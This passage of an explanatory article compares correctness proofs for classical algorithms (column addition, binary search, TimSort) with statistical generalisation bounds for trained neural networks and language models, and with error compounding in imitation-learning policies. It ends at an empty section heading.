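# Generalisation Guarantees of Classical Algorithms, Learned Neural Agents and Hybrid Designs

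## What a guarantee is and how a classical algorithm gets one

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for turning an input into an output. Examples include the school method for adding numbers in columns and the routines that sort lists or find the shortest route on a map. A neural network also turns inputs into outputs, but through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure usually sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones and shifting the weights a little to reduce the error. The network is trained once this procedure has stopped and its weights are fixed.

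Classical algorithms and learned networks both have to generalise, that is, to work on inputs that nobody has tried. A person can reason about an algorithm's instructions, so a proof can cover every valid input, however large. Trained networks seldom come with a comparable guarantee. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) says that algorithms give strong guarantees but are inflexible, while learned systems give few guarantees but adapt to a wide range of problems. A hybrid design joins a learned network to an algorithm, solver, checker or program written by other means, in the hope of keeping some of the guarantees and some of the flexibility.

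Some networks choose actions instead of answers, for example to steer a robot or play a game. The rule such an agent uses to pick an action from what it observes is called its policy. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, defines a policy as a function from states of the environment to actions. Errors in a policy can compound because each action changes what the agent observes next. For example, one steering error may put a vehicle in a situation unlike any in its training examples.

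Training examples come from some process, such as a particular set of cameras or a program that generates random lists of 10 to 20 numbers. A distribution describes this process by assigning each possible input a probability. An input is in-distribution if the process would ordinarily produce it, and out-of-distribution if the process would rarely or never do so. For the random lists, a list of 15 numbers is in-distribution and a list of 10,000 is not. Length generalisation means being correct on inputs longer than any in training. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) points out that networks do well on new data from the distribution they trained on but may do much worse when the distribution changes. It adds that an algorithm works on any valid input, so a network meant to imitate one faces a potentially unlimited difference between training and test data.

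### Four kinds of assurance

Any claim that a system is correct needs a specification that states precisely which inputs are allowed and what the output must satisfy. Computer scientists often call these the precondition and the postcondition. For sorting, Veličković and Blundell give the precondition that the input is a finite list of integers in memory that the program may modify, and the postcondition that the same memory afterwards holds the same integers in ascending order. People offer four different kinds of evidence that a system meets its specification.

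| Assurance | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for all inputs | The output meets the specification on every allowed input, of any size | Whether the specification and the model of the machine are right |
| Statistical bound | The average error over a stated distribution stays below a stated figure, with a stated confidence | Which inputs fail, and everything about other distributions |
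| Proof over a region of inputs | The output meets the specification on every input in a limited set, such as all small changes to one image | Every input outside the region |
| Test result | The system got a certain share of the tried inputs right | Every input that nobody tried |

From here on, "correctness guarantee" means the kind in the top row. Testing can refute such a claim but can't establish it, unless there are few enough allowed inputs to try them all. A quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM illustrates the difference. One failing input is enough to show that an early version of the program is wrong, but to show that version six is correct, the reader has to find an argument.

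### Proving column addition correct

Column addition is a simple example. The allowed inputs are two whole numbers $A$ and $B$ with $n$ decimal digits each, where $n$ can be any positive whole number. If one number is shorter, leading zeros fill the gap. The output must be the decimal digits of $A + B$.

The procedure works from right to left, numbering the columns from 0 and starting with a carry $c_0 = 0$. In column $k$, it adds the two digits and the carry to get $t = a_k + b_k + c_k$. It writes the last digit of $t$ as $s_k$ and sets the next carry $c_{k+1}$ to 1 if $t$ is at least 10 and to 0 otherwise. After the last column, it writes the final carry in front.

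The proof rests on a statement that stays true throughout the run. Let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers formed by the last $k$ digits of $A$ and $B$, and $S_k$ the number formed by the $k$ digits written so far. After $k$ columns,

$$S_k + 10^k c_k = A_k + B_k, \qquad c_k \in \{0, 1\}.$$

After each column, the digits written so far plus the carry, at its place value, equal the sum of the columns read so far. For 478 + 256, the units column adds up to 14, so the procedure writes 4 and carries 1, which is worth 10, and 4 + 10 = 8 + 6. The tens column adds up to 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so the procedure writes 3 and carries 1, which is now worth 100. The digits written so far are 34, and 34 + 100 = 78 + 56.

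Three checks turn the statement into a proof. Before any column, $S_0$, $A_0$, $B_0$ and $c_0$ are all zero, so it holds. Suppose it holds after $k$ columns. The total $t$ is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the new carry is 0 or 1 and $t = s_k + 10c_{k+1}$ exactly. Then

$$S_{k+1} + 10^{k+1}c_{k+1} = S_k + 10^k(s_k + 10c_{k+1}) = S_k + 10^k(a_k + b_k + c_k).$$

By assumption, $S_k + 10^k c_k$ equals $A_k + B_k$, so the right-hand side is $A_k + B_k + 10^k a_k + 10^k b_k$, which is $A_{k+1} + B_{k+1}$. The statement therefore still holds after one more column. The number of unread columns, $n - k$, drops by one each time, so the procedure reaches $k = n$ and stops. The statement is then $S_n + 10^n c_n = A + B$, and writing the last carry in front gives the required digits.

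This is an argument by mathematical induction. The claim holds at the start, and if it holds before a step, it also holds after it. This is how a finite rule can cover infinitely many inputs. However many columns there are, each step uses only two digits and a carry, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, few enough to check by hand. Longer inputs only repeat the step more often. Testing every pair of 20-digit numbers would be infeasible, because there are about $10^{40}$ of them. Chaudhuri makes the same point about programs in general, writing that loops over data of unbounded length generalise by construction.

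Alan Turing described this way of checking programs as early as June 1949, in a Cambridge talk that Leroy (2021) discusses in *How can we reason about software?*, a lecture at the Collège de France. Turing began with the analogy of checking a sum. A checker given only five four-digit numbers and their total, 26104, has to do the whole sum in one sitting because of the carries, but can check the columns separately if given each column's total as well. Turing applied the same idea to a program that computes factorials by repeated addition. The programmer writes down what should be true at chosen points in the program, and the checker verifies the steps between those points in any order. To show that the program ends, the programmer names a quantity that keeps decreasing.

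Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012) give the modern version in *Loop invariants*. A loop is a block of instructions that repeats until an exit condition holds, and a loop invariant is a statement that the starting instructions make true and every pass through the block keeps true. These two facts prove only partial correctness, meaning that if the loop ends, the invariant and the exit condition both hold. Proving that the loop ends requires a variant, typically a natural number that falls with each pass. Their first example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive integers, which subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. The invariant is that the current pair has the same greatest common divisor as the original pair, and the variant is the larger of the two numbers. The invariant must also state that both numbers are positive, because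 if they started as 6 and 0, the procedure would subtract 0 from 6 forever.

Furia and colleagues worked through 21 algorithms this way, including long integer addition, binary search and several sorting methods, and used the program Boogie to check nearly all of the proofs mechanically. A human usually still has to find the invariant, which is the hard part.

### Guarantees about cost and quality

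For a sorting algorithm, a proof can cover running time as well as correctness. TimSort, which Tim Peters designed in 2002 for the programming language Python, cuts a list into runs (stretches that are already in order) and merges the runs in pairs. Its users assumed that its running time was $O(n \log n)$, meaning that for a list of $n$ items it grows no faster than some constant times $n \log n$. For a million items, that is about 20 million basic steps, up to the constant, compared with a million million for a quadratic method. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* that, to their knowledge, nobody had proved this bound until their own earlier preprint, more than ten years after major languages adopted the algorithm. They also sharpened the bound to $O(n + n \log \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the number of runs. A list already in order is a single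 run, so $\log \rho$ is zero and the running time is proportional to the list's length.

Other guarantees limit how far an answer can fall short of the best one. Suppose a city wants cameras at street junctions so that every street has one at one or both ends, at the lowest total cost. This is the minimum vertex cover problem. It is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every instance exactly in reasonable time, and most researchers doubt that one exists. But a fast method has an approximation ratio of 2, meaning that its cover never costs more than twice the cheapest one. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (He and Vitercik, 2025) describes the general scheme behind this method. The method assigns every street a payment, starting at zero. It picks a street with no camera at either end and raises that street's payment until the payments of all the streets meeting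 at one of its ends add up to the price of a camera there. It then buys that camera and repeats the process until every street has one.

Every camera bought is then fully paid for, and each street's payment counts at most twice, once at each end, so the total cost is at most twice the total of the payments. Any other valid choice of cameras also has to cover every street, and the payments around a junction never exceed the price there, so no valid choice can cost less than the total of the payments. The cameras bought therefore cost at most twice the optimum, and the proof works without computing that optimum.

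When an algorithm must commit to decisions before it has seen the whole input, the corresponding measure is the competitive ratio, the worst-case ratio of the algorithm's cost to the cost of the best plan in hindsight. Researchers have extended this measure to algorithms that take advice from a learned predictor.

### What such a proof takes for granted

A proof links a specification to a description of a program. Three things can still go wrong outside that link.

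A specification may omit a requirement. If the postcondition for sorting required only that the output be in ascending order, a program that overwrote the whole list with zeros would satisfy it. Veličković and Blundell's version rules this out by requiring the output to contain "the same integers" as the input.

The input may fall outside the precondition. Binary search requires a sorted array and can miss a value that is present in an unsorted one. Turing's factorial program is a milder case. F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones note, in a commentary that Leroy reproduces, that it appears to compute the factorial of zero correctly, although Turing's assertions do not prove this.

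The real machine may also differ from the one assumed in the proof. Binary search looks for a value in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain it and repeating. The program keeps the ends of the remaining range in two variables, `low` and `high`, and computes the middle as `(low + high) / 2`. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his book *Programming Pearls* and also tested it. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) revealed that this version contained a bug, and that Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same one. The bug in the Java version was found after about nine years, when it broke someone's program.

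The faulty line computes the middle position. Mathematical integers have no upper limit, but Java's ordinary integers occupy 32 bits and stop at $2^{31} - 1$, or 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 1.2 billion and `high` is 1.5 billion, their sum, 2.7 billion, doesn't fit and wraps round to about −1.59 billion. Half of that is a negative array position, so Java halts with an error. In C, the consequences are unpredictable. The error occurs only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, a size that Bloch says was inconceivable when Bentley wrote. Bentley's proof assumed that the line sets the middle to the average of the two ends, rounded down, which is true for mathematical integers but not for all 32-bit ones.

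Writing `low + ((high - low) / 2)` avoids the overflow. Bloch also offered another fix for C and C++, but had to correct it in 2008 because the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined.

Bloch concludes that programs must be tested as well as proved correct. That's reasonable advice, but Bentley's tests and years of everyday use also missed this bug. A proof about the machine's actual arithmetic finds it at once. In Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, a worked example for a Haskell verification library, Levent Erkok models the line that computes the midpoint with 32-bit integers, and an automatic solver reports the overflow. The gap between mathematical and machine arithmetic was there from the start. Turing's claim in 1949 held only for results below $2^{40}$, a condition that he mentioned and then said he had ignored. *A large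 routine*, a study of his program, mentions an early machine with 40-bit words, which would explain the limit.

TimSort shows a subtler failure, an error in the reasoning itself. The algorithm keeps the runs that await merging on a stack, a pile that it adds to and removes from only near the top. Its rules were supposed to maintain an invariant: each run is longer than the one above it, and longer than the two above it combined. Run lengths that obey this invariant grow down the stack at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, so even an enormous list needs only a short stack. Java's programmers relied on this when they reserved a stack of fixed size.

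The rules did not maintain the invariant. A stack with runs of 130, 90, 30 and 20, listed from the bottom up, satisfies it. When a run of 35 is added, the algorithm merges 30 and 20 into 50, because 30 is less than 35, which leaves 130, 90, 50 and 35. It then inspects the top three runs, finds that 90 is greater than 50 + 35 and 50 is greater than 35, and stops. But 130 is less than 90 + 50, and the original program did not check that far down the stack. The broken invariant did not affect the sorting, but it meant that the calculated stack size could be too small, and a carefully built input made the program run out of room and crash. The smallest such input had about 67 million elements, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find the bug.

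de Gouw and de Boer, two of the discoverers, recount how it came to light. They had verified simpler sorting programs with a proof tool called KeY and chose TimSort as the next challenge, since it ran on billions of devices. They couldn't prove it correct, and on closer analysis the reason was that it wasn't. Their team published the finding in 2015 with two remedies: check one run further down, which restores the invariant, or keep the rules and reserve a bigger stack. Python took the extra check. Java took the bigger stack, with a new limit of 49. In OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on arrays longer than 1073741824* (2015), a discussion among Java's maintainers, one reviewer asked where the new "magic number 49" had come from and how anyone knew that it was big enough.

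Java's new stack limit was still too small, as Auger and colleagues showed by building an input that needs a stack of 50. The limit relied on a lemma in the 2015 analysis, which said that the invariant could never fail for two neighbouring runs at once. The proof contained a small error, and the lemma is false. Runs of lengths 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27, in that order, produce two neighbouring failures. The maintainers changed the program again after report JDK 8203864, and OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort* lists the fix for version 11.0.1.

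The details of this episode favour a narrow lesson, that a guarantee extends only as far as the statement that was proved, over a general verdict for or against formal proof. The lemma that failed rested on a pen-and-paper argument. The repair that restores the invariant had a machine-checked proof, which has held up. That proof covered the stack and the absence of this crash, but left out the two long procedures that do the merging.

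### From the world to the algorithm's inputs

These guarantees apply to inputs that are already lists, numbers or graphs, and somebody has to produce those from the real world. Veličković and Blundell illustrate the difficulty with a 1955 report by T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross on bottlenecks in railway networks. Harris and Ross treated junctions as points and tracks as lines between them, and gave each line a single number, its capacity. They could then define the bottleneck as the set of lines with the smallest total capacity whose removal cuts the network in two. This formulation led to decades of work on network flow algorithms. But the capacities were hard to determine. Harris and Ross called their evaluation "to a considerable extent, an art", and knew of no tested formula that included all the relevant variations.

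An algorithm given poor capacities will correctly solve the wrong problem. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) gives the example of a route planner, which must compress everything known about distance and congestion on a street into one number. If those numbers are bad, the directions will be bad too, however good the algorithm is. Some of the data may also be unobservable, in which case the algorithm might not apply at all. The correctness proof still holds, but it does not guarantee the traveller a good route.

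This is the main argument for using networks, since they can take raw data directly. Neural algorithmic reasoning, a field named by Veličković and Blundell, trains networks to imitate the steps of classical algorithms so that they might combine the algorithms' generalisation with the networks' tolerance for messy input. Whether imitation preserves the guarantee is a separate question, and discussions of it often conflate three claims of very different strength.

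### Weights that exist, weights that training finds, weights that someone has checked

The weakest claim is that a function is representable: some choice of weights makes the network compute it. Column addition makes a good example, because suitable weights are easy to write down. Many networks use a unit called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With $t$ the column total as before, set

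$$c_{k+1} = w\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 9) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - 10)], \qquad s_k = \text{the integer nearest to } t - 10c_{k+1}.$$

When the weight $w$ is 1, the bracket gives 0 for totals up to 9 and 1 for totals of 10 or more, so it equals the carry. The induction above proves that this network, applied to one column after another, adds numbers of any length.

General theorems of this type start from a circuit, a diagram of the elementary operations that compute the desired function, and convert it into a network piece by piece. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) constructs networks that reproduce every gate of the circuit and whose size reflects the complexity of the best algorithm for the problem. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) aims for a theorem that does this conversion for any network architecture. It notes that the closest earlier result concerns networks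 on digital computers with finite precision and doesn't carry over directly to real-valued inputs, so the choice of machine model matters here as it did for binary search.

A stronger claim is that the function is learnable, meaning that the training procedure, run on the available examples, will arrive at suitable weights. An existence theorem is no evidence for this, because it doesn't cover examples or training. He and Vitercik offer both a theorem and a trained network. They prove that some setting of the weights makes their network reproduce the approximation algorithm exactly, and so achieve the algorithm's ratio. For the network they trained, they report strong test results on larger and unfamiliar graphs, in places better than the algorithm it imitates. If the network's answer leaves some requirement unmet, a simple rule adds elements until the answer is valid, though they report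 that this is rarely needed. The theorem doesn't guarantee the factor of 2 for the weights that training produced, although the rule does ensure a valid answer. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* describes the field of neural algorithmic reasoning as largely empirical.

A user of the system would want a guarantee that this particular trained network, with these weights, meets the specification. Veličković and Blundell pointed out in 2021 that, even for sorting, experimenters can show that a network works on certain instances and on certain larger ones, but have no guarantee that it works for all sizes, or even for all inputs of one size.

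The adding network shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose training had produced a weight $w$ of 0.999 instead of 1 (an invented figure). Each time a carry passes through a column whose two digits sum to 9, it is multiplied by 0.999. Rounding corrects for small losses, and working through the possible cases shows that the network adds every pair of numbers with up to 57 digits correctly. With 58 digits it fails on 999…9 + 1, where the carry runs through every column. By the last column, the carry has shrunk so much that the network writes a 1 where a 0 belongs. For a random pair of 58-digit numbers, the chance of a carry that runs the whole way is below one in $10^{57}$. Any feasible number of random tests would return a perfect score, and a valid statistical bound on the average error would be extremely low, even though the network doesn't compute addition.

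Only an argument about the actual weights can expose a fault like this or rule it out. The argument takes a few lines for a network with one weight, but larger networks need automatic tools. Chaudhuri describes these tools as having scaled only to fairly small models, because networks are large programs and hard to break into parts that can be verified separately. The adding network can be broken into such parts after a slight change of design. If the program rounds the carry to 0 or 1 after every column, the faulty weight does no harm. Each step again has only 200 possible inputs, which can all be checked, and induction then extends the result to inputs of every length. Researchers have built learned systems this way, using a network for the single step and a proof to cover its repetition.

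## Statistical bounds on the errors of a trained network

Most trained networks are too large and complex for an argument like the one about the adding network. Developers usually count a network's mistakes on a sample of inputs instead, and use the count to calculate a statistical upper bound on its true error rate, which is the probability of a wrong answer on a new input from the same distribution. The bound's tightness depends a good deal on whether the sample was used at all in training.

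### Testing on examples held back from training

Suppose a developer fixes a network's weights and then tests it on 10,000 examples that played no part in training, and it gets every one right. If its true error rate were $p$, a clean result like this would have probability $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. At $p$ = 0.03% that is about 5%, and at higher error rates it is lower still. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.03%. For $m$ tests without a mistake and a confidence of $1-\delta$, the general rule is

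$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The 95% confidence is a property of the procedure, which would give a false bound at most one time in 20 if carried out repeatedly with fresh samples.

A network that makes some mistakes gets a higher limit. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) sets the limit at the largest error rate at which the network would still have probability $\delta$ of making no more mistakes than it did, a rule the paper credits to John Langford. Ten mistakes in 10,000 give a limit of about 0.17%. The calculation uses exact binomial probabilities, so no bound based on the same count can be tighter.

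The rule works for any network, whatever its size and however it was trained. The test examples must be drawn independently from the distribution of inputs that the network will receive in use, and they must not have been used to choose the network. The rule also covers only the average error, so it would not expose the faulty weight in the adding network.

Even a low error rate matters in a long computation. If a task takes 1,000 steps and each step independently has a 0.03% chance of going wrong, $0.9997^{1000}$, or about 74%, of runs finish without an error. To promise that 99% of runs are free of error, the developer would need to show an error rate of about 0.001% per step, which takes about 300,000 tests without a mistake. The induction proof for column addition doesn't weaken as the number of steps grows.

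### Bounds from the training examples

Held-out examples can't be used for training, and a good score on them doesn't explain why training worked. Learning theorists have therefore looked for bounds that use the training examples. This is difficult because training chose the weights to fit those examples. If a network were chosen in advance, a perfect score on the examples would be good evidence that its error rate is low, but with enough candidate networks, one will get a perfect score by luck.

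The simplest bound deals with this by counting the candidates. Let $H$ be the set of all networks that training could return, $|H|$ their number, and $m$ the number of independent training examples. Take one network in $H$ whose true error rate is above $\varepsilon$. The probability that it gets all the examples right is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such bad networks, so the probability that any of them gets everything right is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

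$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in $H$ that makes no training errors has a true error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. Leslie Valiant introduced guarantees of this form, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), in 1984. "Probably" refers to the probability $1-\delta$, and "approximately" to the error bound $\varepsilon$. If $H$ contains a single network, the formula becomes the rule for held-out tests.

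A million weights of 16 bits each can take $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ different settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11.1 million. Dividing this by a million training examples gives an error bound of about 11, or 1,100%, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take more than a billion examples.

Now suppose someone can compress the trained network into a 10,000-bit file, in a format fixed before anyone saw the data. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ such files, so $\ln|H|$ is about 6,931, and the bound at 95% confidence falls to about 0.7%.

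That figure assumes the network makes no errors on the training examples. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, prove the version that allows training errors. For error rates, it adds $\sqrt{(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/2m}$ to the rate on the training examples. This term would be about 5.9 percentage points for the same 10,000-bit network. It is larger than the earlier figure because a square root shrinks much more slowly as the data grow.

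Counting fails if the weights are real numbers, since $H$ is then infinite. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the count. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points that aren't in a row into any two groups, but they can't do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class of dimension $d$ and a learner with no training errors, the bound is roughly $d/m$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For neural networks, $d$ grows with the number of weights, so this bound has the same problem with the million-weight network as the counting bound. Bazinet and colleagues describe VC bounds for deep networks as intractable or vacuous.

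In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks still learned the training set almost perfectly, but they did no better than guessing on new images. With the true labels, the same kind of network did well on new images. A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples must hold in both cases, so it must allow for an error rate close to that of guessing. A useful bound must also depend on some property of the data or of the particular network that training found.

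### Bounds that favour short descriptions

The analyst can give each network $h$ its own prior probability $P(h)$ instead of treating all candidates equally. The derivation is the same, except that each network gets a share $\delta P(h)$ of the allowed failure probability, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces $\ln|H|$. If the prior gives a network with a $b$-bit description the probability $2^{-b}$, the penalty is $b \ln 2$, and the result is called a compression bound. It holds however training found the network, as long as the prior was chosen before seeing the data.

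PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea to a randomised network that draws its weights afresh from a distribution $Q$ each time it runs. In the form that Bazinet and colleagues use, applied to error rates, the bound is

$$\text{average true error} \le \text{average training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution $Q$ from the prior $P$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one network $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(h))$ again. It is smaller if many nearby settings of the weights work about as well, because $Q$ can then spread over all of them.

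In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to compute a non-vacuous bound for a randomised network with many more weights than training examples. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network's certified error rate was about 17% on MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset, while its measured rate was about 2.5%. The bound is loose, but it showed that a network's size does not by itself rule out a meaningful one.

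The preference for short descriptions is easiest to see when the learner is choosing a sentence. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) kept the weights of a Google language model fixed and searched for the best prompt for detecting hate speech. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigned to each prompt. "Is this hate speech?" had a high probability, and with 160 examples the upper bound on its error rate was 46.8% at 90% confidence, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Searching for accuracy alone produced a long prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. It made fewer training errors than the short prompt (8.7% against 13.1%), but its bound was 163%. On test data the short prompt did better, with 11.2% errors against 14.1%.

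### How tight recent certificates are

The best error bounds for image classifiers have improved a lot since 2017. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. ResNet is a family of image networks.

| Data and network | Source | Certified error, at most | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | about 17% | about 2.5% |
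| MNIST, ResNet-18 | Göring and colleagues | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Bazinet and colleagues | 17.4% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Göring and colleagues | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Göring and colleagues | 44.6% | 19.4% |

Much of the improvement comes from data that the certified network did not train on. Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler substitute network, bound its error, and add a limit on how often it disagrees with the real network on unlabelled images. They tried several kinds of substitute on CIFAR-10, and got a bound of 35.1% with compression and 28.1% with PAC-Bayes. The 17.4% in the table came from a substitute trained on a random subset of the data, with the remaining examples used as a held-out test to bound its error. Two older methods, applied directly to the unmodified network, did far worse. One uses the size of the weights and gave a bound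 of about $10^{21}$ percent. The other divides up the input space and gave 90.6%, while random guessing has an error of 90%.

Göring and colleagues retrain the network five times, each time leaving out a fifth of the data. On the images left out, they test a simple classifier that compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. The bound adds up this classifier's error rate, its disagreement with the retrained network, and the retrained network's disagreement with the final one, each with a margin for sampling error. They place the method in the hold-out tradition.

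A plain held-out test still gives a much tighter bound on the error rate. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If nobody has used them to choose the network, 430 mistakes give an upper limit just under 4.7% at 95% confidence, compared with the 12.4% in the table. Someone who only wants to know how often a finished network fails has little reason to prefer the more elaborate bounds. However, those bounds can leave more labelled data for training, and their separate terms may help explain why a network generalises.

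The same paper contains a useful test case for changes of distribution. Göring and colleagues certified nearest-neighbour classifiers built on image representations that networks had learned elsewhere. For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, the best bound was 2.2 points above the measured error. For ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs in the same categories, the gap was about 5.5 points. Sample size seems to explain the larger gap, though they attribute it to the harder setting. The test set was a fifth of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images, and for 2,000 images their formula gives a gap of about 5.5 points at these error rates, whatever the source of the pictures. The bound covers the new photographs because labelled examples of them were used to compute it.

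Certificates for language models are weaker. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million weights, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal certify a loss of at most 14.84 bits for this model, and its measured loss was 7.37 bits. The certified loss is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens, and the measured loss to guessing among about 165. For Gemma-2B, which has two billion weights, the certified bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 bits for uniform guessing and a measured loss of 6.43 bits.

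They reached these numbers by breaking the model's internal activity into a dictionary of features and counting the possible subsets of features instead of the possible weights. This count alone adds about 7 bits to GPT-2's bound. When they identified the active features from a smaller sample, the bound rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous. They concede that an ordinary held-out bound on the finished model would be tighter. With their 70,000 test sequences, it would add less than 0.1 bit to the measured loss. The reason to use their method is therefore that it might explain generalisation, but a bound twice the measured loss explains only part of it.

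Other theorists derive rates of learning rather than a guarantee for a particular model. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, define a simplified random process that generates documents. They bound the error of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, in terms of the number and length of the documents and the size of the vocabulary. They treat several other quantities as constants, so the result describes how the error shrinks with more data but not how large it is.

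The most useful recent certificates concern fine-tuning, which makes small changes to an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a method that has a model attempt problems, uses a program to check each answer, and adjusts the weights towards whatever earned a reward. The original model existed before the training problems were drawn, so the description of the trained model only has to include the change. If the change takes $C$ bits and there are $m$ problems, the certified accuracy is roughly the training accuracy minus $\sqrt{C \ln 2/(2m)}$. With the 456,285 mathematics problems in one of their datasets, a change of 6,000 bits would put the certified accuracy about 7 percentage points below the training accuracy.

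Ordinary fine-tuning changes so many numbers that its bounds were vacuous. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained one copy of the model without restriction, then trained a second copy to imitate it by adjusting only a very small set of numbers, which they rounded to five levels. The bound permits this because it depends only on the final model's description and score. The second copy kept 84–97% of the first one's performance. For Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, the certified accuracy exceeded the original model's measured accuracy by 9–51% across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and was within 6–11% of the tuned model's. This establishes that the training taught the model something that carries over to new problems of the same kind. The guarantee no longer holds if the problems change, unless someone supplies labelled examples of the new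 ones, and nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

### When actions change the inputs

All these bounds assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an agent violates that assumption because its actions affect its later inputs. If the network in the earlier steering example learned from recordings of a skilled driver, its error rate near the edge of the lane may be far higher than in any test on those recordings.

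Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that it departs from the expert's action, averaged over the situations that the expert meets in a task of $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{expected cost of the policy} \le \text{expected cost of the expert} + \varepsilon T^2.$$

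As long as the policy has copied the expert exactly, it faces the same situations as the expert, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most the error rate $\varepsilon_t$ at that step. After that mistake the test results no longer apply, and the policy may do badly at every remaining step, which adds at most $T$ to its total loss. The expected extra loss over all steps is therefore at most $T(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T)$. Since the average of the $\varepsilon_t$ is $\varepsilon$, this bound equals $\varepsilon T^2$.

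With an error rate of 0.03% and 1,000 steps, a policy that always recovered immediately would average 0.3 mistakes per run. The bound allows an extra cost of 300, nearly a third of the maximum. The earlier calculation that 74% of runs would be free of error may therefore be roughly right about how many runs contain an error, but it doesn't measure how much damage follows.

An agent can avoid some of this by learning from its own mistakes. DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes as a standard method, runs the learned policy, collects an expert's correct actions for the situations it reached, adds them to the training data and trains again. The training situations gradually come to resemble those that the policy meets. The method needs an expert throughout training and a safe place for the policy to make its mistakes.

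Later theory suggests the quadratic bound is too pessimistic in some settings and too optimistic in others. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that when situations and actions are discrete, a different training loss may be enough to remove the harmful dependence on task length. But robots mostly choose continuous quantities such as angles and forces, so a learned policy almost never matches the expert exactly, and feedback can amplify the small difference. If the difference grew by 10% at each step, it would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

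*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even if the physical system is stable, both on its own and under the expert's control. The instability comes from the feedback loop between the system and an imperfect copy of the expert. It is unsettled how far a better learner could avoid this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* cites a proof that changing the learning procedure can't prevent the exponential growth. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* reports preliminary evidence that more complex policies may prevent it, and finds that expert data with good coverage of the possible situations does. The case for coverage seems stronger, since recordings that include recoveries show the policy how to act after a mistake.

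### Whole episodes as examples

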